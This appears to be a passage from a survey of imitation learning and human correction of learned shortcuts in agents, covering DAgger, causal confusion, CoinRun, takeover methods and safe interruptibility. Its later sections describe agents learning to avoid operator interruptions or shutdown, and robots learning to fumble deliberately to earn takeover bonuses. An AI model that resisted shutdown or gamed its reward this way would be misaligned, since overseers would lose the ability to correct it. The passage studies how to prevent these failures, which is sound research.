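Here ε′ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. With T = 100 and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound on the extra cost is 10 for behavioural cloning and, if u is 5, 0.5 plus the constant for DAgger. Doubling the horizon raises these bounds to 40 for behavioural cloning and 1 plus the constant for DAgger.

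The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, since the learner's own states may be harder to label correctly than the teacher's. The advantage also depends on whether mistakes can be recovered from. If the teacher can get back on course within a few steps, u is small. On a mountain road without barriers, u could be as large as T, and the guarantee would be no better than before. In practice, DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game with a human teacher and in *Super Mario Bros.* with a planning program as the teacher.

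### When a demonstration counts against a shortcut

Neither bound depends on why the learner makes mistakes. To see how well demonstrations can correct a shortcut, suppose one Pong policy follows the ball, another follows the opponent's paddle, and the two choose different actions in 1% of the states in ordinary play. A demonstration of 100 states then contains on average one state where they differ. If such states are scattered at random, 37% of these demonstrations contain none.

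The paddle-following policy already predicts 99% of the teacher's actions. If a network that learns this shortcut is also wrong in another 2% of states for unrelated reasons, replacing the shortcut would improve its accuracy only slightly. Recording more ordinary games adds more states where the policy and the teacher choose different actions, but these still make up only 1% of the data.

If the teacher plays with the opponent hidden, the paddle-following policy has nothing to follow and perhaps matches the teacher's action half the time by luck. Each of these demonstrations contains about 50 states where the policy and the teacher act differently, as many as 50 ordinary demonstrations combined. If one demonstration in ten is of this kind, the policy can match at most 94% of the teacher's actions overall. The teacher plays the same way in these games, but hiding the opponent makes the demonstrations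 more informative. Peng and colleagues' scene editing achieves something similar by varying the cue across copies of one recording.

DAgger helps with a shortcut only if the learner's own behaviour leads to states where the cue and the right action no longer match. In Pong it mostly does not, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball whoever is playing. A teacher could label thousands of the learner's states and still provide few that distinguish a policy that follows the ball from one that follows the opponent's paddle. DAgger can help more when the cue results from the agent's own actions.

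### Causal confusion

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an excellent predictor of braking, because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. A network that brakes only when the light is on will imitate those recordings well. On the road it never starts to brake, since the light stays off until it does. The network has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause, an error known as causal confusion.

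The researchers reproduced this in five tasks: MountainCar (in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill), a simulated hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Policies trained by reinforcement learning served as simulated teachers. One group of learners received the usual observations, and the other also received the teacher's previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit printed on the game screen. Both groups otherwise used the same networks and demonstrations.

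Learners that were also given the previous action performed worse than those that weren't. Both groups predicted the teacher's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training, but the first group needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the second, or never did. In Pong, the first group predicted held-back actions better but still scored lower when playing. A teacher who judges a cloned agent by how well it predicts recordings could therefore choose the one that performs worse.

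De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving simulation by Wang and colleagues, where the extra information was the car's recent path. The network with this history predicted the recorded driving better than the network without it, but it covered a shorter distance (145 compared with 269) and needed more interventions (2.9 compared with 1.3). It also had more collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4), although these figures varied widely between runs.

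Their correction starts by training one network to imitate the teacher from every possible subset of the observed features. During training, the program hides a random selection of features and marks in the network's input which ones are hidden. The trained network is in effect a large family of policies, each relying on a different subset of features. The program can then search for the right policy in two ways.

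- **Asking the teacher.** The program runs a mixture of the policies, picks out the states where they disagree most, and asks the teacher what to do there. It favours the subsets whose policies agree with the answers.
- **Trial runs.** The program lets the policies act and records only the total reward of each run. It then estimates how much each feature contributes to a good result and tries promising subsets more often.

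With 30 features there are about a billion subsets, so the program cannot try them all. Instead, it treats the features' contributions as separate and adds them up.

Trial runs worked best. In MountainCar and the hopping robot, they let the method identify the true causes and perform nearly as well as the unconfused learners within tens of runs. They also greatly improved play in the three Atari games. Asking the teacher questions closed part of the gap in the first two tasks and took far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for the robot to reach similar scores. The questions did not help in the Atari games, and De Haan and colleagues believe this is because agreement with the teacher is an imperfect measure of how well an agent will score.

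The method also needs features it can switch off separately. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each one mixed several features, the score after 20 questions fell from −140 to −165. For the Atari games, they had to train another network to compress each picture into 30 or 50 roughly independent numbers, and this compression lowered performance somewhat. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a way to find misleading observations without questions or rewards, by varying the task's starting state. In two simple control tasks, the resulting policy performed almost as well as one from which the researchers had removed the misleading features by hand.

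These experiments show that a few well-chosen questions can help more than many ordinary demonstrations. The evidence is weaker for shortcuts that arise naturally, because the researchers planted the misleading cue and used programs instead of people as teachers.

### How many coins to move

A teacher can also provide informative situations and let the agent learn from its reward. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in CoinRun, where the agent starts at the left of each level and the coin is normally at the far right. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels and placed the coin at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of them. They then tested every agent on levels where the coin was always placed at random.

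The agent ran past the coin to the end of the level less often as the share of moved coins in training increased. A reader commenting on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), the team's summary of its work, noted that moving 2% of the coins cut this failure to about a third of its earlier rate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described 2% as enough to prevent the problem, which seems overstated if a third of the failures remained. The commenter also noticed that agents trained with moved coins died or got stuck more often, so the correction may have made them somewhat less competent.

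How often an agent gets the coin can be misleading on its own. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* on levels where the coin had not been moved, and it still got the coin in 59.1% of the random-coin levels. A program that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%. Most of the trained agent's successes were probably accidents, since coins often lie on the way to the end of the level.

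The examples do not have to cover every place the coin might be. When Shah and colleagues spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, the agent learned to find them anywhere. This is encouraging for a teacher who can vary a cue only within a limited range, though position in a platform game is easy to generalize.

The teacher needs to vary the property that the agent should ignore. Koch and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, going by colour rather than shape. Brown and Young's maze agents, by contrast, usually relied more on shape than colour. A teacher who wants gems of any colour should therefore include gems of several colours rather than assume the agent will learn to go by shape.

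Armstrong and colleagues needed even less from the teacher. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and a proprietary algorithm produced two candidate reward functions: one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then select a candidate by choosing between two pictures, each showing a situation that one of the candidates scored highly. After further training on the chosen candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels. An agent trained on the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.4%.

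A single choice helps so much because the algorithm has already reduced the problem to the two relevant possibilities. The company that owns the algorithm ran the experiment, which covers only one game, and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. There is also no comparison with an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, so it is unclear how much of the remaining failure comes from the game's difficulty.

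Even when an agent seems to pursue a single wrong goal, different parts of it may have learned different things. PPO agents have one output, the policy, that chooses actions and another that estimates the value of the current state. In CoinRun, Koch and colleagues found that the value estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the wall passable, the agent walked straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the place where the value estimate was highest. A teacher who corrects the value estimate therefore cannot assume that the policy has changed too.

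### Searching for the situations that matter

The CoinRun researchers knew which cue to vary. The replay methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested can find informative situations without that knowledge. They are forms of minimax-regret training, where the regret of a policy π in a level θ is its shortfall from the best achievable return:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner of its maze. Its regret is zero if the cheese is there. If the cheese is elsewhere and the best policy would earn 0.9 by fetching it, the regret is 0.9. If walls make the cheese unreachable, the regret is zero again, because no policy could do better. This is why the method does not simply look for levels with low returns, which might be impossible ones.

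Training becomes a contest between a program that picks levels with high regret and an agent that learns to reduce it. In theory, this removes the problem of rare counterexamples. If the agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the available levels, including one consisting only of counterexamples. This follows because regret on any mixture cannot exceed the worst case, and an agent that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret everywhere. If the agent cannot see everything relevant, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee weakens.

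The program needs the best achievable return, which is hard to obtain in practice. In the experiments, the most flexible version found this return with an exact solver and could edit levels as well as replay them. It learned the intended goal in all three maze games at every nonzero share of counterexamples tested, down to 0.001%. A more realistic version, which used the highest return the agent had achieved in a level, did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Agents seldom scored well by chance in the levels with few chests, so the program underestimated the achievable return there and neglected the levels that would have exposed the shortcut.

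The researchers suggest training a second policy to estimate the best return. A teacher's demonstration in a few of these levels might also provide this estimate, although they did not test this.

The method also depends on the reward function being correct in the informative levels. If it rewards the shortcut there too, searching for high-regret levels will not reveal the problem.

### Correcting an agent that has already learned

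In the CoinRun and minimax-regret experiments, the informative levels were available from the start of training, but a teacher who discovers a learned bias usually has to correct an agent that is already trained. Brown and Young's two-stage experiment is closer to this situation. Its main result was that the agents kept some of their old preferences.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which a few hidden variables determine how attractive each object is, and training adjusts them to make the current target attractive. They show that each stage of training acts roughly like a projection, moving the variables the shortest distance that satisfies the new objective and changing nothing else.

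As a simplified example, suppose each feature has a weight that starts at zero, and training continues until the weights of the target's features add up to 2. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 1 each. The teacher then retrains the agent on a red ring. Red already contributes 1, so the shortest adjustment adds 0.5 each to red and ring.

| Feature or object | After the red cross | After the red ring |
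|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cross | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross | 2 | 2.5 |
| Red ring | 1 | 2 |

After retraining, the agent goes to the red ring whenever the ring is the only object, but it still prefers the cross when both are present. The retraining therefore appears to have worked if the agent is tested only with the ring. Reversing the two training stages would reverse the preference. Brown and Young found that the order of training could strongly affect what their agents preferred when the two targets shared a feature. Their real agents were more complicated than this example, since some features were more conspicuous than others and training on one feature could affect the weight of another.

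The example suggests that a teacher should include the old target alongside the new one in the retraining situations. The agent would then have to prefer the ring to the cross to succeed, so training should lower the cross's weight. For the same reason, retraining a CoinRun agent on levels where the coin is slightly before the end may achieve little if the agent can still collect it by running right. Levels where the agent has to turn back to reach the coin would be more informative.

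### Copied habits and lost skills

Demonstrations can also introduce faults, because an imitator cannot distinguish the teacher's skill from the teacher's habits. If a driver always keeps to the left of the lane, copying this habit lowers the policy's training error. The guarantees for behavioural cloning and DAgger compare the learner with the teacher, so they do not protect against the teacher's own faults.

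The Pong experiment by de Haan and colleagues may contain an example. Their simulated teacher was a PPO agent, so it may have relied on the opponent's paddle, as the PPO agent tested on LazyEnemy apparently did. If so, its demonstrations would have taught the learner to follow the paddle. The correction for causal confusion would not have removed this reliance, because the paddle would have been a true cause of the teacher's actions. The method discarded the printed digit and kept the ball and both paddles. De Haan and colleagues had no reason to check for this problem, since they were testing for a different one.

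Scene editing can make copied habits worse. If the user takes an unnecessary detour in one demonstration, a program that makes 81 recoloured copies also repeats the detour 81 times. Recordings from several teachers would help with personal quirks, but not with mistakes that the teachers share. Further reinforcement learning can remove a copied habit that lowers the reward, as a detour usually does, but it doesn't discourage habits that leave the training reward unchanged.

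Retraining on a small set of corrections can also damage skills the agent already had. The same network weights determine its behaviour in every state, and a training set of ten corrected situations does not penalize changes elsewhere. An agent retrained only on Pong with a hidden opponent might learn to track the ball and forget how to aim past an opponent it can see. None of the experiments above measured this forgetting. The increase in deaths and stuck runs in CoinRun is a different effect, because those agents learned from ordinary and altered levels together from the start.

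DAgger retrains on all the data it has collected, which offers some protection against losing old skills, because a new policy that loses one makes more errors on the old examples. A reinforcement learning agent can get similar protection if the teacher mixes ordinary situations with the corrective ones. The mixture needs enough ordinary situations to preserve old skills, but not so many that the shortcut is again right nearly all the time, which was the original problem.

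## Taking over the controls

A teacher can also correct an agent while it is running by temporarily taking over the controls. When a safety driver grabs the wheel of a self-driving car that is drifting towards a parked van, the takeover shows that something went wrong, roughly when it went wrong, and what to do instead. A recorded demonstration shows only what to do.

Takeovers are well suited to correcting learned biases because they collect data in the states where the bias causes mistakes. In the LazyEnemy version of Pong, for example, a teacher would have to step in repeatedly, and each takeover would cover states in which following the opponent's paddle is wrong. The teacher would not need to know that the agent's reliance on the paddle was causing the mistakes.

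Most experiments on takeovers involve robots that are still learning a task, not competent agents with a single learned bias. The experiments show how well different learning rules use takeovers and which distortions those rules introduce, but they are only indirect evidence about removing an established bias.

### Copying what the teacher did

The simplest rule treats each takeover as a short demonstration. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) adapted DAgger to human teachers this way (HG stands for "human-gated"). In DAgger, the teacher labels the learner's states without steering, which is hard for people because they rely on seeing the effects of their own actions. Some versions randomly switch control between teacher and learner at every time step. This feels to the teacher like a delay in the controls, and people often overcorrect in response.

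In HG-DAgger, the teacher decides when to take control and keeps it until they choose to give it back. The program records

D = {(oₜ, aₜ) : the teacher is in control at time t}

where oₜ is what the agent observes and aₜ is the teacher's action. It then adds these pairs to the earlier data and retrains the policy, as in DAgger.

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behavioural cloning on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 of the driver's actions and then collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. The researchers suspect that the apparent delay had begun to spoil the driver's labels.

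HG-DAgger also estimates where the trained policy is unreliable. The policy consists of several networks, and HG-DAgger measures how much they disagree whenever the teacher steps in. It uses the average disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers as a warning threshold. This may work poorly for shortcuts, because networks that have all learned the same shortcut will agree while making the same mistake.

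The method depends on a teacher who can spot trouble and react quickly. It also leaves some of the information in a takeover unused, since the program learns from the recovery but not from the actions that made it necessary.

### Penalizing what came before

A correction can be a poor example to copy even when the teacher was right to step in. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid getting so close.

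RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) uses the teacher's decision to step in as the reward. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to make takeovers rare, although the agent might do this in ways nobody wanted. The teacher's actions remain in the training data as experience, but the agent does not have to imitate them.

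The penalty also lowers the value of earlier mistakes. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that always leads to a penalty of −1 five steps later has a value of −0.9⁵, or about −0.59.

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on a simulated robot hand that rotates a pen and on two simulated walking robots. The teachers were also simulated, with three skill levels for each task. The table shows average scores across those levels, where 100 is a reference expert's score.

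| Method | Pen | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF | 77.8 | 103.8 | 108.5 |
| RLIF with randomly timed takeovers | 35.1 | 67.1 | 90.9 |
| Best DAgger variant | 54.0 | 67.4 | 51.3 |
| Behavioural cloning | 54.1 | 44.5 | 64.8 |

Luo and colleagues report that RLIF did 2 to 3 times better on average than the best DAgger variants, but the averages in their table show a smaller advantage, between 1.4 and 2.1 times. Its advantage was largest with weak teachers. When the hopper's teacher scored only about 15, RLIF reached 108 and HG-DAgger reached 25. With the strongest walker teacher, one version of HG-DAgger scored slightly higher than RLIF (112.7 to 109.0).

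These simulated teachers were much better at judging actions than at choosing them. They stepped in with high probability, typically 95%, whenever a separate value estimate rated their own action as clearly better than the agent's. This estimate could come from a far better policy than their own. When the researchers made it less accurate, the agents learned worse policies. An agent that played like a weak teacher would also provoke few takeovers, so the penalty does not by itself push the agent to do better than the teacher.

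Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes, the arm fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in every test. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth with 95% success. The person's timing was evidently informative enough for these two tasks.

### When people step in, and how well they do

HG-DAgger relies on people making good corrections, and RLIF relies on them stepping in at the right moment. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked both assumptions. Eight people familiar with operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 time steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers scored the actions using value estimates from a strong policy they trained for each task.

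RLIF's simulated teachers react to a single bad action, but the people generally stepped in when the robot seemed stuck. Although the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, the value of its situation had typically levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. *UniIntervene* (2026), a study of automated takeovers on real robots, similarly concludes that the main problem in such training is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure.

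This makes RLIF's penalty less precise. With a discount factor of 0.9, a mistake the robot made nine steps before the penalized step receives only 39% of the penalty, while the harmless actions in between each receive more.

The corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps the robot would need to finish the task after a given action, and divided this by the number it would need after the best action. A perfect action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. People's demonstrations averaged 1.91, while their takeovers averaged 3.16. In 83% of takeovers, the robot made slower progress than it would have under the strong policy, and in 30% it ended up further from the goal. The person's action was better than the robot action it replaced in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

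People also often used a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned. They might grasp an object from the left, for example, while the final policy grasped it from the right. Either grasp can work, but a robot that learns a mixture of the two might reach for the middle.

Eight participants is a small sample, and they could control only the position of the robot's hand and its gripper. The scores also depend on one trained policy's value estimates, which may be too low for strategies the policy never learned. This could make the human actions look worse than they were, particularly in the unusual states where takeovers happen. Still, the gap between takeovers and demonstrations was large and appeared for every participant.

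### When a bonus rewards the mistake

If corrections are often poor but still point in a useful direction, the agent could treat them as suggestions about what to try. Q-OIL adds a bonus to the task reward on every step of a takeover. A carelessly designed bonus seriously distorts the agent's incentives, because the agent can learn to make the mistakes that prompt the teacher to take over.

Suppose a robot can grasp an object properly or fumble it. Eight steps after a proper grasp, it receives a reward of 1. After a fumble, the teacher takes over for one step, and the reward arrives 13 steps after the fumble. With a discount factor of 0.9, the proper grasp is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.43 and the fumble 0.9¹³ = 0.25, so the robot should prefer the proper grasp.

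Adding a bonus of 1 for the takeover step raises the value of the teacher's correction from 0.28 to 1.28. A system with only one value estimate calculates the fumble's value from the value of what comes next. Once the robot has learned to make the correction itself, 0.9 of the bonus passes back to the fumble. The fumble is then worth 0.25 + 0.9 = 1.15, so the robot learns to fumble. A longer takeover would make this worse, because every step would add another bonus.

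Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates and training them towards different targets:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. The policy learns to choose actions with a high Q_opt. Both targets use Q_task to estimate the value of taking a′ in s′, and Q_task never includes a bonus, so the bonus cannot spread to earlier steps.

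| Action | One estimate | Q_task | Q_opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper grasp | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Fumble | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Teacher's correction after the fumble | 1.28 | 0.28 | 1.28 |

With two estimates, the robot no longer has an incentive to fumble, but it still has a strong incentive to try the teacher's correction after a fumble.

Experiments showed the predicted distortion. In a simple game on a 20 × 20 grid, a single estimate spread the bonus over all the squares the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck on its way to the goal. On simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL performed about equally well with any bonus between 0.01 and 0.5, while the version with a single estimate got worse as the bonus increased.

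The full method also trains the policy to imitate the teacher's actions, with a small weight of about 0.1. Four people tested it against five alternatives on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed the fewest takeovers. RLIF did not learn the tasks in the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available, which suggests that agents learn slowly from its penalty when people take over at the times they naturally would.

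On a real two-armed robot, the researchers compared Q-OIL with the same training without the bonus. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with none without the bonus. It poured coffee beans into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3. The teacher also had to control the robot for less of the training, at 18% of steps rather than 25% in the first task and 11% rather than 24% in the second. A single run of 10 attempts is weak evidence, but Q-OIL did better on all the tasks.

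When simulated teachers were perfect, copying them worked about as well as Q-OIL. The bonus is most useful when the corrections are flawed.

### Following people only where they agree

Another way to handle flawed corrections is to judge their quality state by state. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, looked at 20 demonstrations of a robot hanging up a decorative knot. People acted consistently when picking up the knot but erratically in the steps that needed precision. The researchers' method, SiLRI, therefore limits how far the robot's action may differ from the average human action:

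|π(s) − β(s)| ≤ κσ(s)

In this formula, π(s) is the robot's action in state s, β(s) is the average human action there, σ(s) is the spread of the human actions, and κ sets how strict the limit is. If people move the arm 10 mm on average with a spread of 1 mm, and κ is 1, the robot must move it between 9 and 11 mm. If the spread is 6 mm, the robot can move it anywhere between 4 and 16 mm, and the task reward determines which movement is best. During training, the penalty for breaking the limit grows in states where the robot keeps breaking it.

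SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time an earlier system, HIL-SERL, needed. HIL-SERL adds takeovers to the robot's stored experience without checking their quality.

However, consistent corrections can still be wrong. If a teacher always brakes too early, the spread of the corrections is small, so SiLRI holds the agent closest to the teacher where the teacher is wrong.

### Corrections when the reward is also wrong

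Q-OIL and SiLRI both rely on the task reward to improve on the teacher. This is risky if the reward caused the bias. In Kangaroo, a teacher could take over whenever the agent starts punching monkeys, but the agent would still earn reward for punching them. As takeovers became rarer, Q-OIL's bonus would have less influence and the old habit might return.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, designed a method called ICoPro for cases where both the reward and the teacher are imperfect. The teacher reviews short recordings of the agent and can name a better action for a state in which it chose badly. The agent does not carry out this action on the spot, so this is not strictly a takeover, but the correction still shows where the agent went wrong and what it should have done. ICoPro repeats three phases:

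1. **Data collection.** The agent acts in its environment, and the teacher corrects some of the recorded actions.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The program adjusts the agent's action values until the agent agrees with a set share of all the corrections so far.
3. **Propagation.** The agent learns from the proxy reward while the program continues to enforce the corrections.

ICoPro enforces a correction with a margin loss:

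L = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_T)

where a_T is the teacher's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and a fixed margin for every other. Suppose the agent values moving left at 2.0 and moving right at 1.5, the teacher says it should move right, and the margin is 0.5. The loss is then (2.0 + 0.5) − 1.5 = 1.0. It falls to zero only when the value of moving right exceeds that of moving left by at least 0.5.

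In the propagation phase, the program also applies this loss to states the teacher has not corrected, using the action a recent copy of the network ranks highest. This keeps the policy from changing too abruptly and reduces the number of corrections needed, but it could help preserve a bad habit in states the teacher has not reached.

In simulations, the teacher corrected at most 1% of the agent's steps. With the larger of two correction budgets, ICoPro scored 1,275 in the submarine game Seaquest, compared with 707 for learning from the reward alone and 790 from corrections alone. In Boxing, ICoPro scored 61.5, compared with 2.0 for the reward alone and 25.0 for corrections alone. But the simulated teachers had learned from the same reward as the agents, so these results mainly show faster learning rather than the correction of a faulty reward.

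A driving simulation is more relevant because the researchers tested several faulty rewards in it. Agents that learned from the reward alone often ended up driving poorly, while ICoPro reached the teacher's level with each reward. It also worked when the researchers replaced up to about a quarter of the corrections with random actions.

The most direct evidence about a faulty reward comes from a test in which human teachers gave fewer than 500 corrections per game. In Seaquest, the researchers wanted the agent to rescue divers, which the proxy reward did not properly encourage. The corrected agent rescued an average of 3.2 divers per game, compared with 1.9 for an agent trained on the reward alone for 46 times as many steps. An agent that only copied the human corrections rescued 2.1. In the driving simulation, where the reward only penalized crashes, the corrected agent learned to overtake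 at high speed. It still crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for copying alone.

### The first moments of a takeover

The quality of a correction can also change during a single takeover. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator in a motion-capture suit takes control of a humanoid robot when it is about to fail. Even skilled operators often began by hesitating, pulling the robot's hand back or adjusting to its posture. A robot trained with HG-DAgger, which copies everything the operator does during a takeover, did worse on both test tasks than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated too.

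ROVE splits each takeover into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage. It deducts 1 point for every step and 500 points at the end of the adaptation stage, so states before the 500-point penalty get lower value estimates than states after it. ROVE uses these estimates to label each recorded action as good or bad, and steers the trained policy towards the good ones. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster.

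The researchers also tried placing the penalty at the start of the takeover, which is closer to what RLIF does. The operator's hesitation then counted as part of the recovery, and success at the whiteboard task fell from 65% to 50% with otherwise identical settings. This is weak evidence, because with 20 trials each the difference is only three successes. A simpler solution is to discard actions close to the switch to human control. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trained policies on data from 96 robots, did this before copying the remaining actions.

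Some takeovers do not demonstrate the task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes pulling a robot back for protection from showing it how to recover. If a teacher pulls the arm away because someone has walked too close, training the robot to copy every takeover may teach it to retreat from the task.

The handover itself can also cause a failure. If a robot hand is holding a drill while the operator's own hand is open, switching to the operator's pose makes the robot drop the drill. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a gesture jump in *Hand-in-the-Loop*. Their system starts from the robot's current pose and adds only the operator's movements since the takeover began, so the robot keeps its grip if the operator does not move.

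In a task with a bread clip, this reduced the jump by 99.8% compared with direct switching. When operators placed small parts, failed grasps fell from eight to one across ten trials. But operators found the drill's trigger slightly harder to press, succeeding in 8 of 10 trials rather than all 10.

The smoother handovers also produced better training data. The researchers took a policy trained on 20 hours of demonstrations and added one hour of new data. Correction data improved it more than another hour of demonstrations did, by an average of 19% across three long tasks. The best data generally came from shared control, where the operator adjusted the robot's movements without replacing them. Li and colleagues think this is because the robot stays closer to situations it would reach on its own. One possible drawback is that the recorded movement combines the operator's input with the robot's,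 so a policy trained on it also learns from any old behavior the operator did not cancel.

Earlier takeovers could avoid some of these problems. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a headset that shows the robot's planned movement in the real workspace, so the teacher can step in before the robot carries it out. The program then pairs the abandoned plan with the teacher's correction from the same state, giving the robot a direct comparison between a bad action and a better one.

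### When to hand control back

A teacher who stays in control too long adds training examples of things the agent could already do. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) argue that this dilutes the correction, and they tested a program that decides when to switch control. It compares the camera images and the robot's planned movements with a memory of successful runs. If two checks in a row find no good match, the teacher takes over. The robot keeps planning in the background and regains control once two plans in a row match the memory again.

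After two rounds of training on seven tasks, robots corrected with automatic switching succeeded 80.0% of the time, compared with 68.6% when the operator decided when to switch. Automatic switching also took less operator time, an average of 123 seconds per task rather than 180. Training on ten additional full demonstrations per task gave a success rate of 56.0%. Manual switching was slightly better in two of the seven tasks.

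This kind of monitoring is less suited to catching learned biases, because it detects unfamiliar situations rather than unwanted behaviour. When a CoinRun agent runs past a coin that someone has moved, its actions still match the memory of successful runs, and the picture may look similar enough that the program doesn't call the teacher. A person who knows what the agent should be doing would notice the mistake immediately.

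Frequent help can also hide how good the agent has become. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) therefore let the robot work without help for short periods during training, and lengthened these periods as it succeeded. The rest of the time, a second learning program chose between the robot's own policy and two kinds of automatic help: steering the robot back to a previously successful path, or following a task plan written in code. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate without help rose from 0% to 88%.

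Across five tasks, this system succeeded 89.7% of the time after people controlled only 0.77% of the training steps. HIL-SERL succeeded 83.7% of the time, with people controlling 54% of the steps. However, the new system still intervened in 56% of training steps, almost always automatically. Much of the teacher's work had moved from operating the robot to programming its helper. When Lin and colleagues removed the coded plan, success fell to zero in both tasks they tested.

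The number of takeovers is therefore a poor measure of whether a correction has worked. *Physical AI* warns that takeovers can hide an agent's failures unless the records show who was in control at each moment, and that fewer takeovers do not mean improvement if failures increase. The count also falls when a teacher gets tired or stops noticing the agent's habit.

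## What an agent learns from being overridden

An override is any replacement of the agent's action by a person or a program, whatever its purpose. An agent can learn from an override even when nobody intends to teach it. If an operator stops a robot to prevent an accident while ordinary reinforcement learning is running, the stop changes which states the robot visits and which rewards it collects, and the robot learns from those. The same happens when a safety program replaces a single dangerous command.

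*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. The rewards correctly reflect that carrying is more important. But it rains half the time, and the operator then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot has an incentive to stay in and sort boxes, even though the operator only wanted to keep it dry.

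Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data may not help, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is also likely to introduce a bias. For example, if the operator steps in only when the robot is about to hit something, deleting those trips leaves only the ones that went well, so reckless driving looks better than it is.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that learn neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment:

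executed(a|s) = θI(s)π_INT(a|s) + [1 − θI(s)]π(a|s)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the policy it follows while interrupted, such as standing still. I(s) indicates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the agent should be interrupted in state s, for instance because someone has pressed a stop button. The number θ caps the probability that the agent complies. If I(s) is 1 and θ is 0.9, the agent follows π_INT 90% of the time and its own policy otherwise.

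An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions. This must hold for any rule for when to interrupt (I) and any policy imposed during interruptions (π_INT), with some schedule that raises θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, towards 1. The probability starts lower because an agent that is always stopped at the warehouse door can never learn what is outside.

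A stop button that sometimes fails is undesirable in a dangerous situation. In the proofs, θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, rises very slowly, for example as 1 − c/log(t) after t steps, where c is a constant. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, who later extended the theory to several agents, note that such slow schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice.

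Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealized agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate can be safely interruptible. This is a counterexample to some researchers' worry that a sufficiently intelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The proof uses a slightly weaker definition of safe interruptibility, based on long-run averages, and no real computer could run the agent.

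### The chosen policy and the executed policy

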